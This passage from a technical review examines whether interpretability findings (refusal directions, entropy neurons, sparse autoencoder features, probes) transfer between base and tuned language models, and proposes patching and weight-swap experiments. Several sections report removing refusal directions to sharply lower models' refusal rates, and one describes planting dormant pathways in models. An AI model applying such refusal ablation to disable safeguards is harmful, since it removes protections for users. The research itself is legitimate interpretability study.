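The base model's refusal direction clearly fails to transfer to Llama Instruct and Gemma. In Qwen, removing it cut refusals from 85% to 13%, nearly as much as removing Qwen's own direction did, though Du and colleagues count this as a failure too. In the supervised-tuned Llama, adding the base direction produced an 85% refusal rate, which they treat as an anomaly. "Limited transfer" is therefore a fair summary, but the extent depends on the model and the intervention.

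In Llama, the base direction also had very low cosine similarity with the directions from the two tuned models. This comparison is imperfect because the prompt formats differed and the chosen directions came from different positions in the prompt: the fourth-last token in the base model, the second-last in the supervised-tuned model and the last in Instruct.

Like Herring and colleagues' neurons, the base direction may reflect the topic of harmful requests more than any decision to refuse. But adding it to the base model raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 59%, so the model's later layers can produce refusals in response to it. Removing it lowered refusals of harmful requests only from 21% to 17%, so testing removal alone would have made the direction seem to hardly matter in the base model.

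### Entropy neurons and confidence

Entropy neurons regulate how confident a model is without changing which token it favours. They sit in the last feed-forward layer and have long write vectors with little direct effect on the differences between logits. They act mainly through the final normalisation. When an entropy neuron lengthens the residual stream vector, the normalisation divides by a larger number, which shrinks all the logit differences and makes the probabilities more even.

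To find these neurons, Du and colleagues computed the variance

$$\mathrm{LogitVar}(w_j)=\mathrm{Var}_v\!\left(\frac{U_v\cdot w_j}{\|U_v\|\,\|w_j\|}\right)$$

where $U_v$ is the vector that the model multiplies with the final stream to get the logit of token $v$. The variance is low if the write vector points about equally towards every token. They took the quarter of last-layer neurons with the longest write vectors and kept the ten with the lowest variance.

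In each of five comparisons between base and tuned models, covering Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, 8 to 10 of the ten entropy neurons were the same. The shared neurons also had nearly the same ratio of vector length to log variance in both models. Earlier research had found that post-training changes models' confidence and often leaves them overconfident. Du and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons can't account for this change.

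Their conclusion is right about the list of neurons. If both models have the same ten entropy neurons with the same write vectors, neither the list nor the vectors can explain the difference in confidence. The activity of these neurons still could, because the selection uses only weights and doesn't measure their activity.

Suppose an entropy neuron's write vector has length 2 and is perpendicular to the rest of the stream, which has length 100. In the base model the neuron's activation is 40, so it adds a vector of length 80 and the stream's length becomes 128. In the tuned model its activation is 10, and the length becomes 102. If the top token's logit would lead its only rival's by 4 without the neuron, the lead is 3.1 in the base model and 3.9 in the tuned one. The top token's probability rises from 95.8% to 98.1%, and the rival's falls by more than half. The neuron is on both lists with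 the same write vector, but its lower activation has made the tuned model more confident.

The overlap of the lists is also less informative than it looks. Post-training usually changes weights by a small percentage, so nearly any list based on weights alone would stay much the same, whatever behaviour it was meant to explain. Du and colleagues did not record these neurons' activations in both models, or give the tuned model's neurons their values from the base model to see whether its confidence returns to the earlier level. Either test could help show whether the neurons contribute to the change in confidence.

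### Reusing sparse autoencoders

Training a new sparse autoencoder (SAE) for every variant of a model is expensive, so it matters in practice whether existing ones transfer. The first tests, in 2024, swapped SAEs between the base and chat versions of several small models. In Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, an SAE trained on either version reconstructed the other's middle-layer activations about as well as an SAE trained on them. The transferred SAEs failed on less than 1% of activations, which were unusually large and mostly came from the start of the text. The swap failed altogether in Gemma v1 2B, probably because the weights of its base and chat versions differ far more than is usual.

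In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths in each. Their SAEs had 65,536 features, of which at most 100 could be active on any token. The share of variance that the base SAEs failed to explain rose by about 5% when the input changed from ordinary web text to chat conversations, and by only another 2 to 3% when the chat model replaced the base model.

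Earlier work had explained such transfer by the similarity of the two models' activations. Galichin and colleagues argue that this explanation is incomplete. They ran both versions on the same text and examined the 13 to 17% of tokens where the cosine similarity between the two activations was below 0.9. Even on these tokens, the base SAE's reconstruction was closer to the chat model's activation than the base model's own activation was, with 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared error. However, the two versions activated different sets of features. The Jaccard similarity between the sets was 0.1 to 0.5, so if each set has 100 features, they share 18 to 67. Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift, meaning that the features remain usable but different inputs activate them.

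The overlap figures need a baseline. The researchers measured overlap only on tokens where the activations had diverged, which makes low overlap more likely. An SAE can also have several features with similar directions, so a small shift in the activation may change which of them is active. Adding random changes of the same size to the base model's activations would show how much overlap to expect without systematic drift.

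### Drift in refusal features

The paper's refusal experiment also includes interventions. In Gemma-2-2B, Galichin and colleagues ranked the base SAE's features by how much more active they were on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, once in the base model and once in the chat model. The two lists of 64 features had only five in common.

They then tried to rebuild the chat model's refusal direction as a weighted sum of the listed features' directions, using only positive weights. The result had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the real refusal direction when they used the 64 features from the chat model's list, and 0.34 when they used those from the base model's list. Both are well above chance, since 64 random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional stream would typically give less than 0.17.

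The difference was larger in interventions on the chat model. Removing the direction rebuilt from the chat list lowered the share of safe responses to 100 harmful prompts from 100% to about 10%, as did removing the real refusal direction. Removing the direction rebuilt from the base list lowered it only to about 70%. Adding the chat-list direction made the model refuse about half of 100 harmless prompts, while adding the base-list direction made it refuse fewer than 5%.

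So features learned from the base model alone are enough to build a direction that controls refusal in the chat model, which is good evidence that refusal doesn't need entirely new directions. But the comparison favours the chat list, because both that list and the refusal direction came from the same chat model's activations. Some of the difference between the lists could also come from the prompt format, because the researchers measured the chat model at the end of its chat template and the base model at a line break after the plain instruction. Running the chat model on the plain format too would separate the effect of the format from the effect of the model.

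More importantly, all the interventions were on the chat model. They show that the listed features affect refusal there, but not whether activating the same features in the base model would also have produced refusals. If it would have, tuning mainly had to change when the features are active; if not, tuning must also have changed how later layers use them. The same uncertainty applies to refusal neurons, where similar activity had different effects. Adding the rebuilt direction to the base model would help resolve it.

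### Good reconstruction and changed effects

The effect formula applies to features as well as neurons. If feature $i$ has strength $f_i$ and direction $d_i$, removing it lowers an output quantity $m$ by about $f_i(\nabla m\cdot d_i)$. An SAE reconstructs the activation vector as the sum of all the $f_i d_i$, so its reconstruction can be perfect in both models even if their later layers, which determine $\nabla m$, respond to the feature differently.

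Poor reconstruction of one important feature can also go unnoticed. If the direction that produces refusals accounts for 1% of the variance in the activations, an SAE that misses it completely can still explain the other 99%.

A stronger test replaces the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measures how much worse the model's predictions get. The later layers then run on the reconstruction, so the test can reveal whether the SAE has missed something they need. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DLM-Scope*, used this test on Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which starts with masked positions and fills them in over several steps rather than writing from left to right. They inserted SAEs trained on the base and instruction-tuned versions into the tuned version at layers 1, 5, 10, 14, 23 and 27. The base and tuned SAEs performed almost identically except at layer 27,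 the deepest tested, where the base SAE increased the prediction loss much more than the tuned one when the model was answering instructions.

This fits with other evidence that tuning changes late layers most, although it doesn't show where between layers 23 and 27 the difference begins. Even this test can't show that features keep their effects, because a perfect reconstruction leaves both models' predictions unchanged, whatever each model does with the features afterwards. Comparing effects requires changing a feature and measuring the output in both models.

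### Features for known and unknown names

A positive case comes from hallucination research. Ferrando and colleagues' 2025 paper *Do I Know This Entity?* describes SAE features that detect whether a model recognises a name, such as that of an athlete or a film. The SAEs came from the base model, but their features also steered the chat model. Activating the features for unknown names could make the chat model refuse questions about people or things it knew, while activating those for known names could make it invent details about ones it didn't know.

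This is much better evidence of a causal role than good reconstruction would be, because the features changed the chat model's behaviour in the direction their meaning suggests. Ferrando and colleagues think that chat tuning reuses a recognition mechanism already present in the base model. Tuning could well have added the link between that mechanism and refusal, since developers often train chat models to decline questions about unknown names, while nothing in a base model's training particularly favours declining. The result therefore supports a causal claim about the chat model but doesn't show that the features had the same effect before tuning.

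The SAE study also makes Gao and colleagues' account of H-neurons more plausible, since both studies trace information relevant to hallucination back to pre-training. But the two studies examine different units, and evidence that SAE features affect the chat model can't replace the missing intervention on H-neurons in base models.

### Carrying probes through a fitted map

The studies discussed so far apply a base model's direction or SAE to the tuned model unchanged. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) first translate a direction from one model to another. They run both models on the same unlabelled prompts, fit a linear map that predicts the second model's residual stream from the first's, and pass the direction through that map before using it in the second model. Most of their 110 main comparisons involve instruction-tuned models from different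 families, but they also tested four base models, including transfer to and from each one's tuned version.

The tests with base models covered two kinds of tool. One is a direction that scores candidate answers by how correct they are, calculated from 50 labelled questions. The other is a probe that separates positive from negative film reviews. The researchers report recovery,

$$R=\frac{E_{\text{carried}}-E_0}{E_{\text{native}}-E_0}$$

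where $E_{\text{carried}}$ is the accuracy with the translated tool, $E_{\text{native}}$ the accuracy with the second model's own tool, and $E_0$ the starting point, which is the model's ordinary accuracy for answers and 50% for reviews. If accuracy starts at 50%, reaches 70% with the model's own tool and 66% with the translated one, recovery is 80%.

They fitted one map on 5,400 ordinary questions and another on the same questions plus unlabelled prompts like those the tool reads. The table gives mean recovery in percent between base models and their own tuned versions. ARC contains school science questions, and TruthfulQA contains questions about common misconceptions.

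| Tool and direction of transfer | Pairs | General map | With task prompts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, base to tuned | 4 | 44 | 80 |
| ARC, tuned to base | 2 | 34 | 92 |
| TruthfulQA, base to tuned | 4 | 85 | 99 |
| TruthfulQA, tuned to base | 4 | 98 | 101 |
| Sentiment, base to tuned | 4 | 90 | 101 |
| Sentiment, tuned to base | 4 | 107 | 97 |

Random directions passed through the general map recovered far less, at most 23% and often below zero, so the translated tools evidently carry relevant information. The differences between rows are less certain because these results come from a single seed and at most four pairs. In the main comparisons, ARC recovery through the general map had a standard deviation of about 22 points across seeds for the same pair of models.

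The map matters because it can only capture directions that vary in its training data. Armstrong and colleagues fit it by ridge regression, which shrinks directions with little variation towards zero. If the data's total squared variation along a direction is $s$ and the penalty is $\lambda$, the map keeps a share $s/(s+\lambda)$ of that direction. It keeps 90% when $s = 9\lambda$ but only 20% when $s = \lambda/4$.

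They define a coverage score $c$ as the length of the tool's direction after this shrinkage divided by its length before. If the two models correspond linearly, the angle $\theta$ between the expected translated tool and the expected native one satisfies

$$\sin\theta\le\kappa\sqrt{1-c^2}$$

where $\kappa$ is at least 1 and depends on the pair of models and the tool. For refusal, the general map had an average coverage of 0.88, which allows an angle of 28 degrees even if $\kappa$ is 1. With task prompts, coverage rose to 0.995 and this angle shrank to 6 degrees.

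The general map's training data, for example, included 600 ARC questions without candidate answers, but the correctness direction is applied to a question together with an answer. A poor result with that map could therefore come from a lack of suitable training data, even if the two models represent correctness in the same way.

A good result is also ambiguous. With task prompts, base models' tools recovered 88% on ARC, 97% on TruthfulQA and 93% for sentiment in tuned models other than their own. These figures are close to those for the base models' own tuned versions, and the ARC figure is higher. The other models mostly come from different families, where neurons with the same index don't correspond to each other. Recovery through a well-fitted map is therefore weak evidence that post-training preserved anything at the level of neurons. The general map gave a base model's own tuned version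 a modest advantage on all three tasks, but with so few pairs this is only suggestive. A better test of what the shared base contributes would compare the map with copying the direction unchanged, as Du and colleagues did.

Armstrong and colleagues did test refusal causally between instruction-tuned models. Adding a translated refusal direction recovered 54% of the native effect with the general map and 102% with task prompts. The 102% partly follows from how a refusal direction is defined, as the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. A map that predicts the second model's activations on such prompts will turn the first model's difference into roughly the second's. A base model's refusal direction might therefore steer its tuned version after translation, even where copying it directly fails. Armstrong and colleagues left out refusal in base models because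 those models don't refuse reliably.

### The results by claim and test

The evidence for transfer is strongest for directions that represent truth or correctness. There is less evidence for individual neurons, where the only result here is the overlap of entropy neurons, which comes from weights. The table groups the results by the claim they address.

| Claim | Test | Result | What it leaves open |
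|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Base truthfulness probe on tuned models | Accuracy within 5 points of the tuned model's own probe | Which neurons supply the information |
| Detection | Base correctness and sentiment tools through a fitted map | 44 to 90% recovery with general data, 80 to 101% with task prompts | Whether the shared base matters |
| Detection, indirectly | Reconstruction with base SAEs | Good in most models, but failed in Gemma v1 2B and at Dream's deepest tested layer | Whether features have the same effects |
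| Causal | Base activations patched into tuned models | Nearly always worked, while the reverse often failed | Why the reverse failed |
| Causal | Base truthfulness direction added to tuned models | Effect within 0.04 of the native direction's | Truthfulness in free text |
| Causal | Base refusal direction added or removed in tuned models | Mostly weak, with exceptions in Qwen and supervised-tuned Llama | How far token position and format matter |
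| Causal | Base SAE features used to steer chat models | Changed refusal and hallucination | Whether the effects were the same before tuning |
| Localisation | Causal tracing maps | Correlations of about 0.97 or more, with one exception | Which neurons are involved, and how similar unrelated models would be |
| Localisation | Lists of entropy neurons | 8 to 10 of 10 shared | Activity and causal effect in either model |

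## How to test whether a finding transfers

Few studies change the same neurons in the same way in a base model and its tuned version. Existing methods are enough for this experiment, but several small choices can create a false difference between the two models or hide a real one.

### The procedure

1. Choose the neurons in one variant and freeze the list. In the other variant, intervene at the same layers and indices without a new search. Neurons at the top of a noisy ranking are there partly by luck, so their effect tends to shrink on new prompts even in the same model. Both variants therefore need prompts that played no part in the selection. Repeating the test with a list from the other variant covers neurons that the first search missed.

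2. Give both variants the same tokens and intervene at the same positions. If the test covers a whole answer, both should process the same fixed answer instead of writing their own. Templates matter a good deal. When *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) patched activations from one prompt template into another within a single model, average recovery was only 0.21 to 0.28 in three base models, and the median was at most 0.07. A chat model in its chat template could therefore differ from a base model on plain text even if tuning had changed nothing relevant. Running the tuned model on both formats shows how much the format contributes.

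3. Apply the same intervention, and decide what "same" means. Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 in the base model and 8 in the tuned one, and each unit of activation adds 0.5 logits to the margin in both. Zeroing the neuron lowers the margin by 2 logits in the base model and 4 in the tuned one, but raising its activation by 1 adds 0.5 logits in both. The neuron has become more active, while the later layers respond to it as before. Running both interventions separates these two kinds of change, which Ahmad and colleagues' comparison of base and instruct models couldn't do.

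4. Record logits as well as answers, and report the margin before the intervention. Counts of changed answers can miss an equal effect in a variant that starts far from the threshold, as with refusals in base models. The two logits are also worth reporting separately. When Yavuz patched 12 neurons on two-step questions, the final answer's logit fell by a median of 3.7 and the intermediate answer's rose by 4.1. Zeroing another group of 12 worked mainly by lowering the final answer's logit (by 5.4, against a rise of 2.7 for the intermediate answer).

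5. Do the same to random neurons from the same layers, in both variants and with several random sets. Yavuz drew only one set per question, but in one experiment he added a useful second control, neurons with high activations and low estimated effects. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) tests random sets of different sizes and repeats its patching with 20 random pairings of texts. However, it counts changes in a probe's prediction, which can't establish an effect on the model's own output.

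6. Report the noise ceiling and confidence intervals. In Yavuz's two-step experiment, rewording a question hardly changed which subsets of the 12 neurons had the largest effects, with median correlations of 0.97 to 0.98. That could serve as a ceiling. If the correlation between a base model and its tuned version were 0.7, different wording would be an unlikely explanation. Numerical noise matters too. He ran this experiment in bfloat16, and repeating interventions with a different batch size changed individual effects by up to 0.125 to 0.5 logits, depending on the model.

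With $E$ for the average effect of an intervention, the quantity to estimate is

$$D=\bigl(E^{\text{tuned}}_{\text{selected}}-E^{\text{tuned}}_{\text{random}}\bigr)-\bigl(E^{\text{base}}_{\text{selected}}-E^{\text{base}}_{\text{random}}\bigr)$$

$D$ needs its own confidence interval. Suppose that, after subtracting the random neurons' effect, the selected neurons lower the margin by 0.30 logits in the base model and 0.15 in the tuned one, each with a standard error of 0.10. Only the base effect is statistically significant, but the difference between the two effects is 0.15 with a standard error of about 0.14, which is compatible with both no change and a complete loss. These data therefore wouldn't show that the effect disappeared or that it transferred.

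Because both variants are run on the same prompts, researchers can compute the difference between them for each prompt and then resample the prompts. This usually gives a narrower confidence interval than treating the two variants as independent samples.

### Zeroing and patching can disagree

Whether a finding appears to transfer can depend on the choice of intervention. The clearest evidence is Yavuz's capital-city experiment, in which the model chose between two options labelled A and B. The table shows how far the margin for the right answer fell when the activations of the 12 neurons were replaced in different ways.

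| Replacement | Fall in margin | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 27% | 26 to 30% |
| Average over other capital questions | 0% | −1 to 0% |
| Values from a question with the same correct letter | 0% | −1 to 1% |
| Values from a question with the other correct letter | −1% | −2 to 0% |
| Zero, in 12 random neurons instead | 0% | 0 to 0% |

These neurons looked convincing by the usual standards. Their separate effects added up almost exactly to the group's effect, and the group also worked on reworded questions. Neuron 692 in layer 14 had the strongest effect on all ten questions, even after Yavuz swapped the two options. In hindsight that was a warning, because a neuron that matters most for every question is unlikely to carry the answer to any of them.

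Setting the neurons to zero removed their steady signal, while replacing their values with those from other questions preserved it. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that patching and ablation can disagree even in an idealised network. Patching a component can flip a decision even if removing any single component doesn't, because the effects of the two interventions depend on different quantities.

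The interventions sometimes agree. Yavuz selected 12 neurons in Qwen3-1.7B by zeroing on two-step questions. Setting these neurons to zero lowered the margin by 131% of its original size, and replacing their values with those from other questions lowered it by 137%.

A comparison of variants therefore needs both zeroing and patching in each model. If zeroing the capital-city neurons had the same effect in a tuned model as in the base model, that would show only that the steady signal survived. If patching did nothing in either variant, the results would match, but there would be no effect to transfer. A researcher who zeroed the neurons in the base model but patched them in the tuned one would report that tuning removed an effect, when the difference came from the change of intervention.

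### What the subsets imply

In the two-step experiment, Yavuz measured every subset of each group of 12 neurons and found that a few neurons were usually enough to flip the model's preferred answer. For a question about who killed the father of the main character in *The Lion King*, four neurons flipped the answer from Scar to Simba in Qwen3-1.7B, while it took at least seven in Gemma-3-1B and at least eight in Llama-3.2-1B. Across all the questions where the answer flipped, the smallest subset that flipped it had between one and eight neurons.

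In 17 cases, separate subsets of neurons could each flip the answer: 3 of 10 questions for Qwen, 7 of 10 for Llama and 7 of 8 for Gemma. Given this redundancy, searches in a base model and its tuned version might pick different subsets even when each subset works in both models, so each one needs testing in both.

Measuring every subset of neurons in both variants would also show whether tuning changed which neurons matter or only made the model more confident. If it only made the model more confident, the subsets would keep their effects in logits, but fewer would flip the answer. The subsets' ranking by effect size would change if different neurons now mattered.

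The comparison also needs a control for disruption, because one variant may be easier to disrupt than another. Patching in values from an unrelated two-step question lowered the margin by 85 to 92% of its original size, about half as much as the matching values did, so part of the effect was general disruption. But the neurons were largely specific to each question. When Yavuz patched a group selected for one question while testing a different question, using values that should have flipped the second question's answer, the margin fell by only 9 to 18%, compared with 152 to 189% on the original question.

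All four models in the study are base models with at most 1.7 billion parameters, and the interventions act only at the last token of the prompt. The results therefore don't show whether these neurons keep their effects after tuning, but the same method could be used to compare variants. Tuned versions of all four models exist, so this comparison would be fairly easy.

### Replacing activations with another variant's

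Researchers can also run both variants on the same text and copy activations from one into the other. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* does this along a single direction. The researchers took models fine-tuned on documents containing false facts, for example about baking, and compared them with the models before this fine-tuning. They averaged the difference in activations on unrelated text, then replaced the fine-tuned model's activation $h^{\text{tuned}}$ with

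$$\tilde h = P\,h^{\text{original}} + (I-P)\,h^{\text{tuned}}$$

where $P$ keeps only the component along the average difference and $I-P$ keeps everything else. On the fine-tuning documents, this raised the prediction loss in all three models they tested, so the shift along that direction had been helping the models predict those documents. On ordinary text, it lowered the loss in the Qwen and Llama models, which suggests that the shift was a form of overfitting.

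In Gemma 3 1B, the loss on ordinary text rose slightly, but replacing the component along unrelated activation differences raised it about as much. The researchers think the two Gemma models' activations had diverged so much that almost any replacement was disruptive. A rise in loss after copying activations across models therefore means little without a baseline from unrelated replacements.

For a single neuron, putting the base model's activation into the tuned model lowers the output quantity by about

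$$\bigl(z_j^{\text{tuned}}-z_j^{\text{base}}\bigr)\bigl(\nabla m^{\text{tuned}}\cdot w_j^{\text{tuned}}\bigr)$$

Cross-model patching, which copies a neuron's activity from the base model into the tuned model, isolates the contribution of the neuron's changed activity, given the tuned model's write vector and later layers. If the activity hasn't changed, the patch does nothing, however much the neuron's effect has changed. Researchers can therefore miss a changed effect when activity is stable, unless they also ablate the neuron in each model.

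*Alignment is Localized* (2025) swaps a whole layer's activations between a base model and a tuned one, then measures the change in the log-probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. Swapping the activations at every token is equivalent to running the early layers of one model followed by the late layers of the other. This method can help locate the depth at which tuning matters, but not the individual neurons.

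### Right output, wrong mechanism

An intervention can produce the expected answer through a mechanism that the model never normally uses. Suppose a later neuron becomes active only when its input exceeds 10, and no ordinary prompt raises that input above 8. A patch that pushes the input to 12 might flip the answer through this neuron. The researcher would then wrongly conclude that the patched activation normally controls the answer.

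Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, built dormant pathways into four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before, but unusual activations could switch them on. The tasks were subject–verb agreement and choosing "he" or "she". After each successful intervention on the residual stream, they disabled the planted pathway and checked whether the answer flipped back. If it did, the intervention had worked through the wrong mechanism.

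Checking whether the patched activation looked unusual was a poor way to detect patches that succeeded through the wrong mechanism. On the pronoun task, two standard measures of distance from natural activations identified these patches with AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46, below the 0.5 expected by chance. Their activations were often closer to natural ones than those of genuine successes, perhaps because a small change is enough to activate a planted pathway.

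Liu and Chen got better results by looking at later layers. They recorded each later neuron's activation range on ordinary prompts with the same answer, then repeated the intervention while holding every later neuron within its range. If much of the margin disappeared, the answer had depended on unusual activity. This test was good at identifying interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism (AUROC 0.82 to 1.00) when the planted pathway drove individual neurons outside their ranges. When each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination of activations was unusual, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models.

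Interventions found by optimisation are especially prone to this problem. One method trains a direction so that swapping activations along it changes the answer. On the pronoun task, when the planted pathways drove neurons outside their range, 81 to 100% of this method's successes worked mostly through those pathways. A high success rate after such training is therefore weak evidence about how a model normally works.

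In unmodified models, the standard interventions seemed to depend on out-of-range activity at most 0.8% of the time. A small check found no such cases among 591 successes in base Qwen2.5-1.5B and one among 599 in its Instruct version. But the check detected at most 2.6% of planted cases in which only the combination was unusual, so it can't rule out cases of that kind. It also used plain prompts without a chat template.

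Activations that are normal in a base model may be unusual in its tuned version. A patch could therefore flip the answer in both models, but through the normal mechanism in one and an unused pathway in the other. Setting neurons to zero can cause the same problem. For Yavuz's capital-city neurons, the distance from their usual values to zero is about 20 times the typical variation in those values. Patching in values that the receiving model produces on other prompts is safer, though the patch can still combine them in an unusual way.

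### Transplanting weights

Copying weights changes how the receiving model computes an activation, instead of supplying the activation directly. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) explain in *Dynamic Weight Grafting* that patching a component's activation can restore a fact learned in fine-tuning either because the component retrieved the fact or because it passed on what earlier layers had retrieved. Copying only the component's weights leaves its input as the receiving model computed it, so the component itself must contribute to restoring the fact.

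One experiment used four models fine-tuned on invented facts about which actors appeared together in films. At each token, the model could run with either its original or its fine-tuned weights. Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and the last token of the prompt gave nearly the full accuracy of the fine-tuned model, while using them everywhere except at those tokens gave almost none. However, the experiment swaps large parts of the network, so it doesn't test single neurons.

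*NEX* comes closer to testing transfer, by moving neurons from a Thinking model into the matching Instruct model. It selects neurons that first become active while the Thinking model explores possible solutions, then rates them as useful if the model uses them heavily afterwards and redundant if it doesn't. Moving the useful neurons raised the Instruct model's accuracy by 7.77 percentage points at 8B and 1.99 at 32B, while moving the redundant ones lowered it slightly at both sizes.

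This is evidence that the transplanted weights can improve reasoning even when the rest of the network comes from the Instruct model. But each transplant moves both the read weights and the write vector, so the gain could come from different activity, a different contribution to the residual stream, or both. The experiment also doesn't include random neurons from the same layers, which would show whether the useful neurons are special or the redundant ones are unusually unhelpful. It measures how much the transplant adds to accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the original neurons at those addresses had the same effects in both models.

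In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) copy weights one component at a time from an instruction-tuned model into its base version. For a neuron, they copy the gate, up-projection and write vectors. They measure the effect inside the model, using a direction extracted from the tuned model that separates prompts with an instruction from the same prompts without it. The two models differ in their alignment with this direction, and they measure how much of that gap the copied weights close.

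Sun and colleagues also copied activations between the same models, and this picked out different components than copying weights did. For an instruction to write in capital letters, copying activations pointed mainly to attention heads in the middle layers of Llama-3.2-3B, while copying weights pointed more to neurons in early layers. They suggest that the early neurons produce the signal and the heads collect it and pass it on. This would explain why a component can look important when its activations are copied, even if training hardly changed its weights.

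### A two-by-two weight swap

None of these experiments shows how much of the change in a neuron's effect comes from its own weights and how much comes from the rest of the network. The effect formula suggests a simple design that would, using four models: the base model, the tuned model, and a copy of each with the same neuron's weights taken from the other. In each model, researchers ablate that neuron on the same prompts and record how far the margin falls. The numbers in this table are invented.

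| | Rest of the network from the base model | Rest of the network from the tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron's weights from the base model | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Neuron's weights from the tuned model | 0.3 | 1.2 |

The neuron's effect rises from 0.2 logits in the base model to 1.2 in the tuned one. Replacing the neuron's base weights with its tuned weights adds 0.1 logits, and replacing the rest of the network with the tuned version adds 0.9. Each replacement adds the same amount whether the other part comes from the base or the tuned model, so the neuron's own drift accounts for a tenth of the increase and changes elsewhere in the network account for the rest.

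To see where these numbers could come from, hold the neuron's activation at 1, so that its effect is $\nabla m\cdot w_j$. If training changes the write vector by $\Delta w_j$ and the gradient by $\Delta\nabla m$, the new effect is

$$\nabla m\cdot w_j+\nabla m\cdot\Delta w_j+\Delta\nabla m\cdot w_j+\Delta\nabla m\cdot\Delta w_j$$

In the example, these four terms are 0.2, 0.1, 0.9 and 0. The last term can be nonzero because training changes the neuron and the later layers together, and could turn the write vector towards a direction that those layers are learning to use. Suppose the effect with only the rest tuned were 0.7 instead of 1.1. The neuron's own drift would then add 0.1 in the base network but 0.5 in the tuned one, so no single figure would describe its contribution. Researchers would have to report both figures, or the 0.4 that appears only when both parts change.

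"The rest of the network" includes earlier layers, which can change the neuron's activity, and later layers, which determine the response to it. To separate these effects, researchers could set the neuron's activation to the same fixed value in all four models and compare each model's margin with its margin when the activation is zero. If the 0.9 disappears, the change was in the neuron's activity, and if it remains, the later layers are responsible.

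Sun and colleagues' transplants seem to be the closest published experiments to this design. They measure what a neuron's new weights add to the base model, but do not ablate the neuron in the resulting hybrid. A neuron whose weights did not change in training therefore scores exactly zero, even if changes elsewhere have raised its ablation effect from 0.2 to 1.1.

A full two-by-two test of every neuron would take a long time. Exact transplants took Sun and colleagues about 25 hours in the 3B model and about 20 days in Llama-2-13B. A gradient estimate took less than half a minute in either model, but its top 1,000 neurons agreed with the exact list only 80% of the time in the smaller model and 49% in the larger one. The estimate is therefore better suited to choosing candidate neurons than to measuring their effects.

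Hybrids that swap a few frozen neurons are easy to build, because each differs from an existing model in only three weight vectors per neuron. Swapping large groups is riskier. Nief and colleagues found that their mixed models sometimes put most of the probability on common words such as "the", so researchers should check that a hybrid still predicts ordinary text well. The two-by-two comparison would also need 32-bit precision, because an effect of 0.1 logits is smaller than the noise Yavuz measured in bfloat16. He ran his capital-city experiment in 32-bit precision for a similar reason.
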